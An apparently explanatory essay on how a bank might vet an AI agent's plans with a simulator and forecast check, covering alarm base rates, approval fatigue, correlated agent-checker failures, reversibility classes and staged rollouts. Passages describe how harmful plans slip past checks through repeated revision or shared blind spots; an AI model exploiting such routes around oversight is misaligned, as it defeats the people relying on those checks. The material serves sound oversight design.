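*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models did better when they could try out an action in a simulator before taking it. In the tasks that involved acting, which were grid games, navigation and moving objects with a robot arm, the simulator was an exact copy of the environment. Six of the models had a lower average success rate with the simulator than without it, one was unchanged, and two improved by only one or two percentage points. Simulator errors can't explain these results, because the copy was exact.

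Some models rarely used the simulator. GPT-5 consulted it in 21% of these tasks and never consulted a video-generating one when answering questions about images. Llama-4-Maverick consulted it in nearly every acting task and still did worse. Across the study, agents misused about 15% of the predictions. They often simulated a single guess to confirm it, or simulated repeatedly without acting. When Qian and colleagues made consultation compulsory, average performance fell further. They suggest simulating several different options and comparing the results, which is closer to how the bank would compare drafts of a notice.

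These are older models, and advice can work in other designs. Pham and colleagues got better outcomes in simulated conversations by giving the agent a forecast for every candidate action, so it never had to decide whether to ask for one.

The experiments with SafePred and those by Zhao, Qian and their colleagues cover computer tasks, household tasks, games and questions about images. None of them tests whether forecasting effects on society makes an agent safer. Agents may well misuse forecasts in the same ways at the bank, but the accuracy figures don't carry over. Nobody can try an action on a copy of 400,000 savers, as a program can on a copy of a computer's files.

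### What an alarm means when harm is rare

Suppose the bank's check has a recall of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and that 20 of 1,000 plans are harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful plans | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Harmless plans | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 63 | 937 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 63 flagged plans, or 22%, are harmful. In general, if *π* is the share of plans that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

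$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

With the same check, this share would be 93% if half of all plans were harmful and 1.4% if one in a thousand were. A supplier who tests a check on a benchmark full of dangerous plans can therefore report a much higher share than the bank will see in practice.

If the check blocks every plan it flags, the bank loses 49 harmless plans to stop 14 harmful ones. This is worthwhile if a harmful plan does, on average, more than 3.5 times as much damage as a needless block. Causing a bank run is far worse than delaying a reminder, but some of the 49 may be fraud warnings, and blocking those also harms people.

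Six of the 937 plans that pass are harmful, so the risk per plan has fallen from 2% to 0.64%. This reduction is useful but a poor basis for clearing a plan whose failure could bring down the bank.

Referring flagged plans to a compliance officer lets some of the harmless ones go ahead, but the officer never sees the six harmful plans that the check wrongly cleared. If the officer recognises 80% of the harmful plans referred, the combined recall is 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%, lower than the check's 70% alone. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests approve them by reflex. An officer who approved every referred plan would be right 78% of the time and might take years to notice the problem. At 200 plans a year, the bank would refer about 13, few enough for one person to study properly, but a company vetting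 10,000 plans a day would refer 630 a day.

Letting the agent revise a blocked plan gives harmful plans another way to pass the check. If the check misses each harmful version with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of three passes is 1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66%. The misses probably aren't independent, but repeated attempts still favour versions that the simulator misjudges, as picking the best-scoring of many drafts does. The bank should therefore count attempts and send the plan to a human after the second block.

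The measured recall may also be too high if the agent and the check use the same language model. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies an older idea from software testing to this problem. If *b* is the chance that the agent makes a harmful mistake in a given situation, and *t* is the chance that the check misses it, the share of plans in which a harmful mistake gets through is

$$E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b, t)$$

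The covariance is positive if the agent makes more harmful plans in situations where the check misses a larger share of them. Suppose half of the bank's plans come from situations that are easy to judge and half from hard ones. The agent makes a harmful plan 1% of the time in easy situations and 3% in hard ones, and the check misses 10% of harmful plans in easy situations and 50% in hard ones. If the testers spread their harmful examples evenly over both, they measure an average miss rate of 30%, or a recall of 70%. They would expect 0.02 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 6 harmful plans to get through. The true number is 8, because the agent makes most of its harmful plans in hard situations, so the check's recall on them is only 60%.

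Ghanem hypothesizes that when the same model is used to build, defend and test software, its failures in those tasks coincide. Studies of related cases suggest the same. The bank can test this by comparing the check's recall on the agent's own harmful plans with its recall on harmful plans from other sources.

### Using the simulator to find failures

Edmonds and ní Aodha cite the collapse of the cod fishery as a warning and argue against using agent-based models to predict the effects of policy at all. Such models contain many untested assumptions. Modellers have no general theory for choosing which social mechanisms to include, and leaving out a single one can change the result completely. The society itself may also be too unpredictable. They recommend running the model to discover some of the things that could happen, without estimating how likely each one is.

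They illustrate this with a simulated sea. Starting from plants, the program evolves plant-eaters and then predators, and saves the ecosystem so that every test begins from the same state. They ran the simulation 20 times at each fishing level, with different random events each time. The average catch was largest when boats took 50 fish per time step. But at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one run.

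The number of fish in this model rises and falls irregularly even without fishing. With fishing, a stock that falls low can collapse when it would otherwise have recovered. Someone who looked only at the average catch would have recommended 50 and missed this risk. Edmonds and ní Aodha claim only that nobody can rule out the real sea behaving this way.

Once a modeller has found a possible failure, the simulation can also help them choose what to measure so that people notice it early. For the bank's notice, the early signs might be withdrawals on the first morning, the load on the app, and the share of savers who open each message.

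A list of possible failures isn't enough to decide which plan to stop. A determined search will probably find a run on the bank after any notice, or even after none. If the bank stopped every plan with a disaster on its list, it would stop them all. A short list doesn't show that a plan is safe either, because Edmonds and ní Aodha's method finds only some of the possible outcomes, as they acknowledge.

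The list is more useful if someone turns each failure into a question to answer. For example, the engineers can say whether the app would cope, and if it wouldn't, the bank can stagger the notice. For the live count, no record shows how strongly savers would imitate each other. The list shows what that decision depends on, but someone has to make it without a forecast they can trust, using a rule the bank chose beforehand.

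Investigation also takes time. If the simulator lists 30 possible failures for each of 200 plans a year, the staff will have 6,000 to look into and will soon stop reading them. The bank should use this method only for the few plans that could do serious damage.

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) describes a year of work with a university's emergency team on a language-model simulation of 13,000 people. The researchers conclude that such simulations can be useful in practice under specific conditions, and that a central difficulty is getting users to trust them the right amount. Emergency teams can use the simulation to look for blind spots in an evacuation plan, then check any they find in the actual building.

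### Who answers for the forecast

*We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) starts from two dangers. A simulation may be wrong, often without its users being able to tell, or it may be right and serve someone with bad intentions. A simulation of a crowd can improve an evacuation plan or help an attacker do more harm. Likewise, a simulator that the bank could use to predict which wording would start a run would be valuable to anyone who wanted to start one.

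One proposal sets three preconditions for governments that use language-model simulations of society. The first is that nobody should treat a simulation of marginalised people as a neutral technical result. The historical records used to check it may reflect unfair treatment, so more such records won't fix the problem. The modellers should also test the simulation against what the people it represents report, and state which differences between those people it leaves out. Where they can't, the policy record should say prominently that the simulation doesn't apply to that group.

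The second is that the people a simulation represents should help shape it. They should have a say in the scenarios, the outcomes and the assumptions about behaviour before anyone builds the model. Later, they should receive the results in plain language and have a formal chance to dispute them. Luo and colleagues think asking for comments on a finished simulation is not enough.

The third is accountability. The official record should name the person or organisation responsible for each important choice. Whoever commissions the simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by a decision should be able to challenge it. Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish and update reports on who built the simulation, how they validated it and how it has performed in use.

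This argument is about what ought to happen and includes no experiment showing that the preconditions prevent harm. Meeting some of them for every letter a bank sends would be impractical. But the bank could still ask customers, including savers who can't use the app, which harms to measure, and do this once for each type of plan. Independent validation matters most if the forecast can block or clear plans, because the team that built the agent will usually want its plans to pass.

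### Matching authority to the plan

The bank should set the simulator's authority separately for each type of plan, starting with what the bank could undo. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts agents' actions into five classes of reversibility. It counts an action as exactly reversible only if somebody has a full record of the earlier state, the agent can restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Content sent to outsiders therefore belongs in the least reversible class, even if the sender can delete the message. The bank's notice is in this class, and so is the live count, because savers can remember the number after the bank takes it off the website.

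Their classes are a starting point for judgement, not a measurement. One of the two authors reviewed 148 actions with an AI system's help, agreeing with the draft list on 75, rating 67 as less reversible and only six as more reversible. If people disagree about whether a plan is reversible, it is safer to treat it as irreversible.

The bank should next consider the horizon, measuring it in rounds of imitation as well as in days. It should then consider the simulator's record on plans of the same type and at the same horizon. The table uses invented test results to show how these considerations might combine.

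| Type of plan | Can the bank undo it? | When the main danger appears | Test record | What the forecast may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New order for answering helpline calls | Mostly, within minutes | Hours | Good against a fixed limit | Pass or block alone |
| Routine letter | No, but the worst likely harm is small | Days | Picked the better letter in 171 of 180 comparisons | Choose between drafts, with spot checks by staff |
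| Notice about slow transfers, to all savers | No | Two days, with several rounds of imitation | Good for ordinary weeks, but none included a run | Block or refer, but never clear alone |
| Several warnings a month | No | Six months | None | List failures for staff to monitor |
| Live count of withdrawals | No | Hours, with many rounds of imitation | Picked the better plan in 9 of 20 comparisons | List failures, and hold the plan back unless staff can rule out the worst |

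The forecast may block the notice about slow transfers but not clear it. A needless block would delay the notice, while a false clearance could do the bank far more harm. For an urgent fraud warning, a delay may be the greater danger, so a block should go straight to a person who can overrule it.

Before giving the forecast any authority, the bank can run the simulator in shadow mode, recording its verdicts while staff decide as before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a typical path for automated controllers, from offline tests to shadow mode to a limited trial. Operators move to full use only after testing their monitoring and their way of reversing the change.

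Plans that pass should also start small if they can't be undone. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer networks, notes that a change may be correct once complete but unsafe while it is being applied. The bank's notice carries a similar risk, because the app may cope with where the money ends up but not with everyone moving it on Thursday. The bank could send the notice to 4,000 savers, check the results, and widen the group in stages.

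*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), which concerns changes agents make to themselves, calls for such a trial to have an explicit stop condition and someone with the authority to stop it. It also warns that restoring the old configuration doesn't reverse effects outside the system. The bank's stop condition therefore has to allow for withdrawals still to come. If each round of imitation takes a day and every 100 withdrawals prompt 75 more, the first day's withdrawals are only a quarter of the eventual total. To keep the total below 20%, the bank has to stop the trial when withdrawals reach 5% on the first day. If every 100 withdrawals prompt 90 more, the limit is 2%.

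Stopping can't recall the notices already sent, so the first group should be small enough for the bank to cope even if everyone in it withdraws and some of them alarm their friends. The bank also has to wait between stages at least as long as the harm takes to appear. That is feasible for withdrawals but not for savers who gradually stop reading warnings, so the bank has to keep measuring open rates long after the last stage.

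*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends automatic triggers for reversing a release, followed by continuous monitoring that prompts new tests when conditions change. The bank could apply the same rule to the simulator's authority. If withdrawals fall outside the forecast range more often than the bank expected from the simulator's tests, the simulator should go back to only giving advice for that type of plan. The same should happen when the supplier replaces the language model, or when the agent starts proposing a kind of plan the tests never covered.
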